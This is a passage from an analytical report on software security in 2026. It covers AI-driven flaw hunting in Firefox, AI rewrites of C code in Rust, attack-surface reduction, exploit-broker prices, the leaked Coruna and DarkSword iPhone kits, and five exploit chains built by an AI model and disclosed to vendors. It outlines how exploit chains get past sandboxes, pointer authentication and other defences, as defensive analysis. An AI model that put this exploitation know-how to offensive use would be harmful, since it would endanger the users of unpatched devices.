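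Dang and Duong say that three layers in Safari would each have stopped the same exploit, and that Chrome has three layers with equivalent functions.

| What the layer does | Safari | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a corrupted array away from other memory | Gigacage | V8 sandbox |
| Stops the attacker from redirecting the program with a changed pointer | Pointer authentication | Trusted pointers |
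| Stops a hijacked page from starting other programs | WebContent sandbox | Renderer sandbox |

They contrast the few hours spent on Ladybird with months of work by a specialist team just to take over Chrome's renderer, without escaping its sandbox. They attribute the gap to 18 years of security engineering. Four months later, XBOW took six days to exploit Chrome, including the sandbox escape, which made the gap much smaller.

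But the layers stopped this exploit, which Claude had written for a browser that lacks them. Against Chrome, it would have looked for a different one. Ladybird is also easier to exploit because it is unfinished and few people have searched it for flaws. Some of the difference between a few hours and six days therefore comes from Chrome having fewer easy flaws left, but we can't tell how much from these two cases.

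## AI on the defenders' side: Firefox repairs, C rewritten in Rust, and smaller attack surfaces

Maintainers of browsers and libraries can run the same AI models on their code as attackers can. They can use the models to fix flaws, rewrite old C code in Rust, or block outside access to code that doesn't need it. Mozilla, Google and Anthropic each published one such effort in 2026.

### How Mozilla searched Firefox

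Mozilla had experimented with AI code review for a few years, using models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and list suspected flaws, but too many of the reports were wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the improvement in 2026 to stronger models and to agents that check their own reports. An agent writes and runs a test case meant to trigger the suspected flaw, and drops the report if it can't reproduce the problem.

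Mozilla built its system on top of its equipment for fuzzing, a method that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. The work went through four stages:

1. Each agent got one source file to search, with a prompt that amounted to saying that the code contained a bug and asking for a test case.
2. Many agents ran in parallel on separate virtual machines.
3. Mozilla removed duplicates of known bugs and sorted the rest by severity.
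4. Engineers wrote, reviewed and tested a fix for each one.

The first searches used Opus 4.6, and Mozilla later switched to Mythos Preview. Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the bug, but Mozilla bases it on the type of crash and doesn't build an exploit to check, so 180 isn't a count of usable exploits. If 5% of the 180 were exploitable with standard defences on, as in the ExploitGym tests, nine could have been used in an exploit chain. This is a rough estimate because ExploitGym tested other software.

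Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, counting all its releases.

| How the bug came to light | Fixes in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's system with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Outside reports | 41 |

In 2025 Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 Firefox bugs a month, so April's total would have taken 14 to 21 months at that pace. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

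### Sandbox escapes and the frozen prototypes

Mozilla doesn't say how many of the 271 bugs were sandbox escapes. In four of the 12 sample reports it published, a hijacked page process attacks Firefox's privileged parent process, though one of these attacks would also need a flaw in an image decoder. A fifth report describes an escape from RLBox, a lighter sandbox that Firefox puts around third-party libraries within a process. Mozilla calls its selection somewhat arbitrary, so five in 12 isn't a reliable estimate of the share among all 271.

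The agents could modify Firefox's code to look for sandbox escapes, as long as the changes ran only inside the sandbox. This simulates an attacker who has already taken over the process that runs the web page. Mozilla says fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding such flaws and that AI covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly.

Mozilla's logs from the AI searches contain many attempts to escape the sandbox that failed because of an older defence. JavaScript objects inherit behaviour from shared templates called prototypes, and outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes in the parent process. Instead of closing each route separately, Mozilla froze those prototypes by default.

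The freeze should also hold against stronger models, since an attacker can't alter a frozen template. Its scope is small, but it blocks logic bugs that memory tagging would not detect. RLBox did less well, because the published escape used a gap in the checks on data leaving that sandbox.

### Are the flaws running out?

Each fix permanently removes a flaw, so enough fixes should eventually leave attackers with little to find. Mozilla says it hasn't reached that point yet. The jump in April doesn't show how many flaws remain, because a new tool would produce a jump whether Firefox contained 500 flaws or 50,000. A better test would be to run the same model over the same code again after the fixes. If it found far fewer flaws, it would be running out of ones it could find, though a stronger model might still find more.

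*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Google's fuzzer Fuzzilli with BigSleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities in V8 and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Groß thinks 25% is probably too low, and experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 suggest the overlap could be about 60%.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same arithmetic can estimate the total number of flaws. Fuzzilli found 37 flaws and BigSleep found 45. If 25% of the distinct flaws were found by both tools, the two found about 66 between them, with 16 in common. BigSleep then found 16 of Fuzzilli's 37, or 43%. If it also found 43% of all the flaws there were to find, the total is about 104.

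| Assumed overlap | Distinct flaws found | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66 | 16 | 104 | 38 |
| 60% | 51 | 31 | 54 | 3 |

Depending on which overlap is used, either more than a third of the flaws remain or almost none do. The method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the tools work independently. If both tools miss the same difficult flaws, the true total is higher than the estimate. Groß also found that a substantial share of the flaws could be found by only one of the two approaches, so a third approach would probably find more.

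Google has fuzzed V8 for a long time, and the fuzzer still found dozens of vulnerabilities in half a year. The most likely explanation is that V8 keeps changing and new code brings new flaws. A heavily searched program may therefore never run out of vulnerabilities, even if none remain in its oldest code.

The supply of undiscovered flaws in open-source software as a whole shows no sign of running out. By February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had found and validated more than 500 serious flaws with Opus 4.6. By October, six months of scanning with Anthropic's latest models had produced over 29,000 candidate flaws, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Many of those may be false alarms, and the later search was much larger, so the two numbers don't measure a trend. But models have improved on CyberGym, an academic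 benchmark, from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. For now, better models seem to be uncovering old flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google (2024) had already argued that hunting for flaws doesn't address their underlying cause, unsafe code. Rewriting the code in Rust does, but it is slow by hand, so Google's security team tested whether AI could rewrite the giflib image library.

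InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes an automated migration of a C library to Rust that preserved compatibility and speed but still needed human oversight. Jonkers (2026), in *Trifecta Tech Foundation welcomes Google as Gold Sponsor*, presents it as a step in evaluating whether such rewrites are feasible.

Differential fuzzing gives the same generated inputs to the old and new versions of a program and compares the results. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software with mathematical methods, describes doing this for a piece of the Linux kernel that had contained a memory flaw. It copied the C code byte for byte, wrote a safe Rust version that other code could call in the same way, and fed both the same inputs. It kept the step that calculates how much memory to set aside, because the original flaw was a mismatch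 between that step and the later write to memory. Testing a simplified copy with ample memory would have proved nothing, because the flaw could not have occurred in it.

Comparison testing rewards the new version for copying the old one's logic bugs, and it can only compare the versions on inputs that the fuzzer happens to generate. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues give an example from another GIF library, CGIF, which assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the uncompressed data. Only a very particular sequence of operations breaks that assumption, and fuzzers struggle to produce it even when they have run every line of the code. A mistranslation that appears only under such rare conditions could stay hidden for years. In safe Rust, it would more likely produce a wrong picture or a crash than corrupt memory, so the translation can still be worth having.

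### From one library to millions of lines

Machine translation from C to Rust was poor until recently. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) cites a benchmark of 100 C projects on which OpenAI's o1 solved 15% at the first attempt and 37% after repairs. In *SafeTrans* (2026), Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues raised GPT-4o's success rate on 2,653 C programs from 54% to 80% by repeatedly showing the model its errors. They also found that some kinds of vulnerability remained after translation to Rust. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) reports that developers needed 4.5 hours on average to finish translations that had failed some of their tests.

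Larger programs don't fit into one request to a model, so the newer systems divide them. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a system, built for a US military research programme on translating C to Rust, that translates functions, data structures and global variables in small groups. The model receives the full Rust code for functions that the current piece calls directly, and a one-line description of the rest. It also receives examples of how the C program uses the piece, because the author's intent is often unclear from the C code alone.

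By 2026, single developers were using AI to translate whole products. Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript, had 535,000 lines in Zig, another language that leaves memory safety largely to the programmer. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents translated them into Rust in 11 days. The conditions were unusually good, since Bun (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns the project and that its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's reason for the rewrite, which was that many of Bun's bugs were errors in freeing memory. Safe Rust rejects such errors or handles the freeing automatically.

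curl, a C program that fetches data over the internet, got two unofficial Rust versions the same year. The maker of one put its cost at $8,600. Its long-time maintainer was unimpressed. Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, argues that writing code once was never the hard part, and that the AI had unusual help: years of training on curl's own code, excellent documentation and thousands of tests. Neglected libraries, which may need a rewrite most, tend to have none of these.

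The think tank IFP has proposed a "Great Refactor" of important open-source libraries. daily.dev summarises the goal as 100 million lines by 2030 for $100 million, or about a dollar a line. At Bun's pace of nearly 50,000 lines a day, one project would take five to six years and ten in parallel would take about seven months, so translation speed is no longer much of an obstacle.

Checking translated code is slower than producing it. Suppose an engineer can review 500 lines an hour and works 1,800 hours a year. Reviewing 100 million lines would take about 110 person-years, which a few large companies could manage together. Reviewing the 12 billion lines of open-source C and C++ that Watson and colleagues estimate exist would take more than 13,000. Good tests can replace some of the review, but someone has to write them where they don't exist. So it seems realistic to expect that within a few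 years AI will rewrite in Rust most of the parsers and decoders that accept files from strangers, but not that it will do the same for a whole kernel or browser. JavaScript engines would gain least, because Rust wouldn't prevent compiler bugs like the one XBOW exploited.

Rewriting code also introduces new bugs. Botmonster Tech counted 44 security advisories for Ubuntu's Rust versions of basic Linux commands, none of which concerned memory. Ubuntu 26.04 held back the Rust commands for copying, moving and deleting files, but 26.10 still switched to them. The rewrite replaced possible memory errors with logic bugs, which is probably an improvement, but attackers can exploit logic bugs too. The new code also needs maintenance, which Jonkers calls notoriously difficult to fund. Google now pays the foundation behind several hand-written Rust replacements €40,000 a year.

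### Closing off code that nobody needs

A program's attack surface is the part an attacker can reach. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues that fixing flaws one at a time scales badly, because you learn nothing about the remaining flaws from fixing even a critical one. Blocking access to unneeded code protects against all the flaws in that code, including undiscovered ones. For example, Chrome never used the Linux messaging feature that gave attackers a direct route from its renderer to the kernel.

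Anthropic's researchers had Claude examine 25 open-source projects with more than 5 million lines of code. Claude listed over 17,000 settings, 3,842 of which affected a security control, and flagged 493 issues. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports that all 11 projects meant to require a login ran code for people who hadn't logged in. In these 11 projects, Claude counted 93 places where outsiders could reach code unnecessarily, 37 where the program did work or saved data too early, and 61 combinations of settings that weakened the login itself. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*, Anthropic said the exposed code in these projects wasn't immediately exploitable on its own.

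The conflicts between settings look more serious. Across all the projects, Claude found 162 security-related combinations of settings that the software accepted without a warning, and 94 of them switched off a protection. In four unrelated projects, a rule to block a computer by name stopped working if another setting prevented the server from looking up names. In the oldest conflict, which had existed for 21 years, one setting required every visitor to present a certificate, and a second, which was supposed only to delay the check, cancelled it. An administrator who used both had an open server with no sign that it was open. None of the memory-safety measures described so far would help, because the program is running as configured.

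OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, shows how hard it can be to close off code. Outsiders could reach about 4,500 lines of code for an experimental cryptographic algorithm before logging in, even if the administrator had excluded that algorithm. At Google's historical rate for C and C++, 4,500 lines would contain four or five memory-safety flaws, though OpenSSH's developers are careful and the number may well be zero. OpenSSH 10.5 began checking whether the algorithm was excluded before running its code, but Claude then found two gaps in the new arrangement.

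People outside Anthropic also favor reducing the attack surface. Constantin quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who calls it "the one thing that reliably works". SC Media's *Reducing Attack Surface & Evaluating Efficiency in Agents* (2026) ranks removing code among the best security steps in any language, followed by disabling uncommon features and ancient protocols by default. Browsers can remove less than servers can, because a browser has to open whatever a website sends, while a server may not need an old login method. Browser makers can still drop rarely used formats, but this breaks some old pages.

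### Who gains more in the end?

According to Tessl, Anthropic believes AI will ultimately favour defenders. There are good reasons to expect this. Developers see their code first, and any flaw they catch before release never reaches attackers. Mozilla plans to have its system scan each change as it goes into Firefox. A single fix can also break a whole exploit chain, and it protects every user who installs it.

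In a simple model, a program starts with 1,000 flaws, defenders find and fix 10% of the remaining ones each month, and new code adds 20 a month. The total falls toward 200, the level at which monthly fixes equal additions (20 ÷ 0.1 = 200). The other rows change only the number of new flaws.

| New flaws a month | After 1 year | After 2 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 426 | 264 | 200 |
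| 60 (AI triples the amount of new code) | 713 | 632 | 600 |
| 1 (nearly all new code is in Rust) | 290 | 89 | 10 |

Searching more doesn't by itself eliminate flaws, because developers keep introducing new ones. Rust reduces the number of new flaws, and a smaller attack surface puts some of the remaining ones out of attackers' reach. If developers use AI mainly to write more code of the same quality, they can lose much of what they gained by using it to find flaws.

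Even while many flaws remain, steady fixing makes them harder to stockpile. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, a flaw that an attacker saves has a 28% chance of surviving for a year. If a chain needs three such flaws and defenders find each independently, all three would survive about 2% of the time. An attacker could replace lost parts of the chain, as XBOW did, but would have to keep spending resources to do so. These odds don't apply if the attacker has a better model than the defenders and saves only flaws that the defenders' tools can't find.

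The 10% is the doubtful number, because finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of their 29,000 candidates by October and named human checking as the bottleneck. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives later figures of 5,087 vulnerabilities identified in 680 open-source projects, with 629 (12%) confirmed as patched. Some of the others may have been fixed without anyone telling Anthropic. Sergei G's search of Rust packages went better, with 33 of 71 reports fixed or otherwise resolved by August, according to Openwall (2026), but that was a much smaller set.

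Mozilla could put more than 100 people on the problem, whereas many libraries depend on a few volunteers. False alarms hurt these volunteers most. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that models which catch nearly every real bug have also reported convincing but imaginary bugs in correct code. Reports with a working test case waste much less of a maintainer's time. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes, instead of the industry's customary 90 days. That limits how long a flaw stays secret and unfixed, but a volunteer who misses the deadline may see the flaw published before there is a fix.

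Every published fix also creates an n-day, a publicly known flaw that attackers can exploit in software that hasn't been updated. Firefox 150 created 271 of them at once. The added risk is small for a browser that updates itself within days, but when a device gets its updates months late or not at all, each published fix can leave its owner worse off.

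## Exploit prices, leaked iPhone exploit kits and unprotected phones

If hardening is making exploit chains scarce, buyers should have to pay more for them. The prices buyers advertise have risen, but scarcity is only one possible reason. In 2026, criminals infected ordinary people's iPhones with chains that someone else had built for spying. Those chains keep working on phones without the fixes.

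### Awards and brokers' offers

In November 2025, Apple raised its top award for researchers from $1 million to $2 million for a zero-click chain, which takes over a device remotely without any action by its owner. The top award for a one-click chain, which requires the victim to open a link, rose from $250,000 to $1 million. With bonuses, such as those for getting past Lockdown Mode, a researcher can earn more than $5 million. Apple pays its top awards only for attacks on its latest hardware and software, which now include MIE.

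Google pays less for exploit chains. It paid XBOW $250,000 in August for a full Chrome chain, and ForkLog reports that Google's record is the $605,000 it paid in 2022 for a five-flaw Android chain.

Brokers buy exploits in secret and resell them, often to governments. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collected several brokers' public price lists in early 2026. The table adds a 2023 offer from the Russian broker Operation Zero, reported by Paganini (2023) in *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*.

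| Broker | Target | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense | iPhone, zero-click | $5–7 million |
| Crowdfense | Android, zero-click | $5 million |
| Crowdfense | Safari on a phone, one-click | $2.5–3.5 million |
| Crowdfense | Chrome on a phone, one-click | $2–3 million |
| Crowdfense | Chrome on a computer | $1.5 million |
| Zerodium, last known list | iPhone, zero-click | $2 million |
| Operation Zero, 2023 | iPhone or Android | $200,000 to $20 million |

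In 2023, according to SecurityWeek, Crowdfense seemed to offer at most $3 million, so its top price has more than doubled.

### Why the offers are weak evidence

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks price evidence by reliability, with court-confirmed sales first and brokers' public lists, which show offers rather than sales, sixth. Its example of a court-confirmed sale is eight exploits that Williams sold to Operation Zero for $1.3 million. That is $162,500 each, below the bottom of the broker's advertised range. *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (Antipov, 2026) appears to mention the same case, in which a court sentenced a former L3Harris contractor to more than seven years for selling stolen hacking tools to a foreign broker. The comparison with the advertised range is rough, because eight exploits aren't necessarily eight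 full chains and stolen goods may sell at a discount.

Demand can also raise prices. Operation Zero attributed its $20 million offer to "high demand on the market" and didn't mention stronger defences. Its chief executive thought rivals were probably paying more than their outdated price lists showed. Casey Ellis of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told CPO Magazine that $20 million was "irrationally high" for a mobile chain, and said that selling to a Russian broker would violate sanctions. Part of a high offer may therefore compensate the seller for legal risk.

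Crowdfense's buying programme dates from 2024, so unless the broker has changed its list since, its prices predate both MIE and the AI models of 2026. Apple also announced its new awards before those models came out, so neither increase is evidence of which side has gained since.

Awards from vendors and contests aren't market prices either. TrendAI, which runs the Pwn2Own hacking contests, estimates that the broker Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times as much as the contests do for a phone exploit chain, because its customers need the flaws to stay secret. Apple might raise its awards to compete with brokers even if chains were no harder to build.

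Sellers' asking prices are no more reliable. In April, Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) recorded an advertisement for a full exploit chain against iOS 26.4.1 that supposedly worked even on the iPhone 17's chip. The price for an exclusive sale was $17,000, about a four-hundredth of Crowdfense's top offer. The advertisement was probably a scam or an exaggeration, since a seller with a working chain could have earned far more elsewhere.

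### Coruna's five chains

Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits that form five full chains against iPhones. It covers iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1, which Apple released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists every exploit and the barrier it crosses.

| Barrier | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Browser engine (first control of memory) | 5 |
| Pointer authentication | 5 |
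| Browser sandbox | 2 |
| Kernel privileges | 6 |
| The kernel's extra protection for its memory settings | 5 |

Eleven of the 23 have no public vulnerability number, so a count based on public records would miss almost half the kit.

The five browser exploits cover successive ranges of iOS versions without a gap. The first works up to iOS 15.1.1, and the second starts at 15.2. The kit also contains reusable modules for bypassing particular defences. Its builders could apparently replace a part that stopped working and keep much of the rest, as XBOW did with its Chrome chain. Apple says this is much harder under MIE, but Coruna doesn't test that claim because it only attacks older phones.

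Google first caught parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company used them against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group planted the same kit on hacked Ukrainian websites and delivered it to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put it on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites to attack visitors in any location. Google doesn't know how the kit passed between these groups, but suspects a market for "second hand" exploits.

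The browser exploit Google captured from the kit in February 2025 used a flaw that Apple had fixed 13 months earlier, so even the surveillance customer was relying on people who hadn't updated their iPhones.

Once criminals can reuse an expensive exploit chain, the price of a new one is almost no guide to the risk for someone with an old phone. Suppose a government pays $5 million for a chain and uses it on 50 people, which comes to $100,000 per target. If criminals later infect 100,000 phones with the same chain, the original price works out at $50 per phone, and the criminals may have paid little of it.

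### DarkSword and its leak

DarkSword is a newer chain that combines six flaws and works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) found several attackers using it from November 2025 onwards. One group attacked people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat site. Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, used the chain in Turkey and Malaysia. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna in Ukraine added DarkSword to its attacks there.

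These users differed in skill. PARS Defense encrypted its exploits on their way to the phone, while the group in Saudi Arabia ran a version that sometimes chose the wrong exploit for the victim's iOS. This suggests they obtained a shared product and adapted it themselves.

Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all six by iOS 26.3. But in March, hundreds of millions of iPhones still ran the affected versions of iOS 18, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers discover zero-day DarkSword exploit chain in iOS 18* (2026). The code was also easy to reuse. In *Inside DarkSword*, Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki report finding a copy that still had its developers' comments and variable names.

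DarkSword then leaked on GitHub, the code-sharing site. By August, at least seven or eight independent groups were using it, according to research by the security company Censys reported in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп* (Antipov, 2026). Censys examined code from 100 sites linked to the kit and found that the modules for stealing data were identical on all of them, but nearly half had no working exploit chain. The number of attackers had grown much faster than the number of people who could build such a chain.

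Two of the spyware programs that DarkSword installs delete crash reports that could expose it, which makes counts of known attacks harder to interpret. The zero-day Apple fixed in late September was only the second of its kind in 2026, according to *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The low count could mean that chains against current iPhones have become scarce or that attackers have become better at hiding them.

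### Exploits delivered by advertising

Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reports that by November 2026, about 75% of the infections detected by the mobile security company iVerify involved ordinary criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, not the mercenary spyware that Apple had described. iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer scans, but the rate among all iPhone owners could be lower because people who suspect an infection may be more likely to scan their phones.

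Criminals reach these phones partly through advertising. *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) describes an Instagram ad that delivered a DarkSword variant while the user was just scrolling. Advertisers can target people by device and iOS version, so an attacker can show the ad mainly to phones the exploit works on.

Another operation, DeadTag, bought expired web addresses that once belonged to analytics and advertising companies. Thousands of websites still loaded code from those addresses, so the new owner could run its own code on the sites without breaking into them. In *DeadTag*, Helme (2026) counted more than 660 such addresses on sites with an estimated 135 million visits a month. Most visitors saw nothing unusual, but DeadTag appears to sell some of the remaining traffic to the highest bidder. One buyer served Coruna to older iPhones and DarkSword to newer ones.

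A third operation bought its own advertisements, using more than 480 domains to target people in over 47 countries between May and November. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) found leaked code that picks one of four kits according to the phone's iOS version. Besides Coruna and DarkSword, the kits are SilkPath, which covers the iOS versions between those two, and GhostWave, which is for phones that already have the fixes for DarkSword. The leak didn't include SilkPath's exploit or GhostWave's module for iOS 26.3, so it doesn't show whether those work. But the operators clearly want to cover the versions that the original kits miss.

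### How much AI contributed

There is little evidence that AI built either chain. Coruna's exploits target software from 2019 to 2023, and their detailed comments are in native English. Google did find signs of AI in the program that the kit installs to steal cryptocurrency, where some Chinese messages contain emojis and read as if a language model wrote them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) mentions evidence of "artificial intelligence-assisted design" in DarkSword, but that phrase could mean anything from finding flaws to tidying code.

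The kits are therefore better evidence about reuse than about AI, but AI could make reuse easier. The group in Saudi Arabia got DarkSword to work on iOS 18.7 by adding memory positions for that version to an existing exploit. Language models do this kind of tedious, checkable work well. With a capable model, an attacker may need less expertise to extend a documented kit than to build a chain from scratch, though someone still has to supply a new flaw once Apple has fixed the old ones.

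### How slowly protected phones spread

MIE needs new chips, so it spreads only as people replace their phones. Suppose owners replace a random quarter of all phones each year, and every replacement has the protection. The unprotected share then falls to 75% after one year, 56% after two (0.75²) and 32% after four (0.75⁴).

Two changes make this simple model more realistic. First, some people buy used or older models, so perhaps only 60% of replacements for unprotected phones have the new chip. Second, some people replace their phones often, while others keep them until they break. The last column of the table shows an extreme case of this, in which half the owners have a 50% chance of replacing their phone each year and the other half never do.

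| Years since launch | Every replacement protected | 60% of replacements protected | Half the owners never replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 28% | 38% |
| 4 | 68% | 48% | 47% |
| 6 | 82% | 62% | 49% |

Apple's announcement of its new awards gives a total of 2.35 billion active devices, but no figure for iPhones with MIE. About 15 months after these iPhones first went on sale, their share would be 30% under the first column's assumptions and 18% under the second's. These percentages are illustrations, not estimates from sales data.

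The model also assumes that phone makers keep the protection in every new phone, but the Pixel 11 launched without working memory tagging. Even a small share of unprotected phones is a big target. If a billion iPhones were in use, 316 million would still lack MIE after four years in the most optimistic column.

Apple can protect people at high risk much faster. It planned to give a thousand iPhone 17s to civil society organisations for people who might be targeted with mercenary spyware. That makes sense as a defence against expensive, targeted attacks, but it doesn't help the much larger group who might see a malicious advertisement on an old phone.

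### What updates do for older iPhones

Owners of older phones get software updates much sooner than they get new chips, and updates are enough to stop the known versions of both kits. Apple often provides fixes for older branches of iOS too. It fixed the last of Coruna's five browser flaws in iOS 17.3 and, for phones still on iOS 16, in 16.7.5. Updates can also add new software defences, such as the type-separating allocators Apple added in iOS 15 and 17.

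Old iOS branches don't get every fix, though. Google shows Coruna infecting an iPhone XR running iOS 15.8.5. The kit's browser exploit for that range of versions uses a flaw that Google lists as fixed only in iOS 16.2. The XR's owner could have moved to a newer branch, but owners of some older models can't. Google recommends Lockdown Mode for anyone who can't update, and Coruna stops when it detects that mode.

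Updates can't repair some flaws in a phone's chip. In June, the Spanish company Paradigm Shift published research on a flaw in Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which Chawake (2026), in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, describes as unpatchable. Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-hacking tools to police, accused a former contractor of passing its work on the flaw to Paradigm Shift, and argued that publication had made its tool less valuable by drawing Apple's attention to the problem. Police use such tools on phones they have seized, so the flaw is less useful for mass attacks through websites.

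Many people don't install available updates, and app makers have begun to press them to do so. According to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026), WhatsApp announced on 30 November that everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS would have to update over the following weeks. The Hacker News thinks the attacks behind this decision probably involve kits like Coruna and DarkSword. The threat of losing WhatsApp may persuade people who ignore Apple's reminders to update. Someone whose phone can't run a secure version would have to replace it or give up the app.

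## Five AI-built attacks of October 2026 and attacks that need no memory corruption

Most of the attacks described so far combine several memory errors to run unauthorized code. But an attacker may only want to read someone's email or take a server offline. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic published five attacks, built by an unreleased research model, that pursue a wider range of goals. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the attacks need little or no user action. Anthropic ran the attacks only in its laboratory and reported the flaws to the vendors before publishing them.

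### What each attack needed

Baran's *Claude AI Builds One-Click Chrome and Zero-Click Linux Exploit Chains* (2026) describes the flaws, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) lists the conditions and fixes.

| Target | Condition | Separate flaws | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | The user loads a web page | 4 | Code runs outside the browser's sandbox | Chrome 156, 20 October |
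| Safari | The user visits a malicious page | At least 2 | The page reads data from other sites | iOS and iPadOS 26.5.2, 29 June |
| Locked Pixel 9 | The attacker has the phone and a USB connection | At least 3 | The attacker copies photos and other data | Fixed, according to Anthropic, but with no public record |
| Windows server | The server accepts HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol | 1 | The server crashes | April |
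| Linux server | The server accepts multipath TCP, which spreads a connection over several routes | 1, used twice | The attacker runs commands as root | 15 October |

Only the Chrome attack looks like the full chains in earlier sections. It used one flaw to corrupt memory in V8 and a second to escape the V8 sandbox and take over the renderer. The third, a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of two operations), revealed the memory layout of Chrome's central process. The last was a use-after-free in the feature that handles sign-ins. In the test, the Mac's Calculator app opened within seconds of the page loading.

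The Safari attack extracted data without the attacker running code of their own. It began with a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine and got around Gigacage, the layer that keeps corrupted arrays away from other memory. It then used a flaw in the messaging between the sandbox and the rest of the system to read browsing history, cookies and signed-in sessions from disk. A hostile page could therefore read the user's email or bank account, though taking over the whole phone would have needed a further exploit.

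The Pixel attack used no memory corruption. Three flaws bypassed the block on USB data, the approval for pairing with another device, and a six-digit code check. Another weakness let file contents past a fixed restriction.

### What memory safety would have changed

Memory-safety hardening would not have stopped the Pixel attack. The phone has hardware for memory tagging, but the flaws were in trust decisions, and rewriting the same logic in Rust would have kept them.

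The Linux attack, at the other extreme, depended entirely on one memory-safety flaw. Its public record describes a use-after-free, which safe Rust would have prevented.

The attack bypassed address randomisation without a second flaw, because the model used the same race condition twice, first to reveal a kernel address and then to take control. A failed attempt only dropped the connection, so the attacker could keep trying. In the test, revealing the address took 48 minutes and taking control took five.

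Memory tagging might have helped, depending on how the server responded to a wrong guess. Suppose each of the two steps also required the attacker to guess one tag out of 16. If the server kept running after a mismatch, the attack would need about 16 times as many attempts and take about 14 hours instead of 53 minutes. If the first mismatch stopped the server, the attacker would get through both steps without a crash only 1 time in 256, which could make the attack nearly useless for quiet spying.

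Memory safety alone might not have stopped the Windows attack. The attacker only wanted to crash the server, and needed just a few network packets to do it by triggering an out-of-bounds read in the kernel. Safe Rust would have caught the read, but its usual response is a panic, which in a kernel can bring down the machine. Memory tagging and CHERI respond with a fault, which can do the same. To keep the server running, the programmer would have to write code that detects the bad length and discards the packet. Memory safety would still prevent something worse, such as a leak of kernel data.

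In the Chrome attack, safe Rust would have prevented the final use-after-free and might have prevented the race, because it stops two threads from changing the same data without coordination. It might not have prevented the first flaw if that was an error in V8's compiler. MiraclePtr was meant to protect Chrome's central process against stale pointers, so either it didn't cover this pointer or the exploit bypassed it.

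In the Safari attack, memory safety would have removed the starting point but probably not the flaw in the sandbox's messages. An attacker who found another way to control the page's process might still have used that flaw.

| Target | Memory error involved | Likely effect of rewriting the faulty code in safe Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | At the start and the end | Breaks the chain at the last step, perhaps earlier |
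| Safari | At the start | Removes the first flaw but probably leaves the second |
| Pixel 9 | None | None |
| Windows | The only flaw | May still crash unless the code handles the error |
| Linux | The only flaw | Prevents the attack |

Four of the five attacks involved a memory error, so memory safety still matters for most of them. That proportion is weak evidence about attacks in general, because Anthropic chose which ones to publish. But the cases do show that an attacker can steal private data without corrupting memory, as in the Pixel attack, and take over a server without chaining separate flaws, as in the Linux attack.

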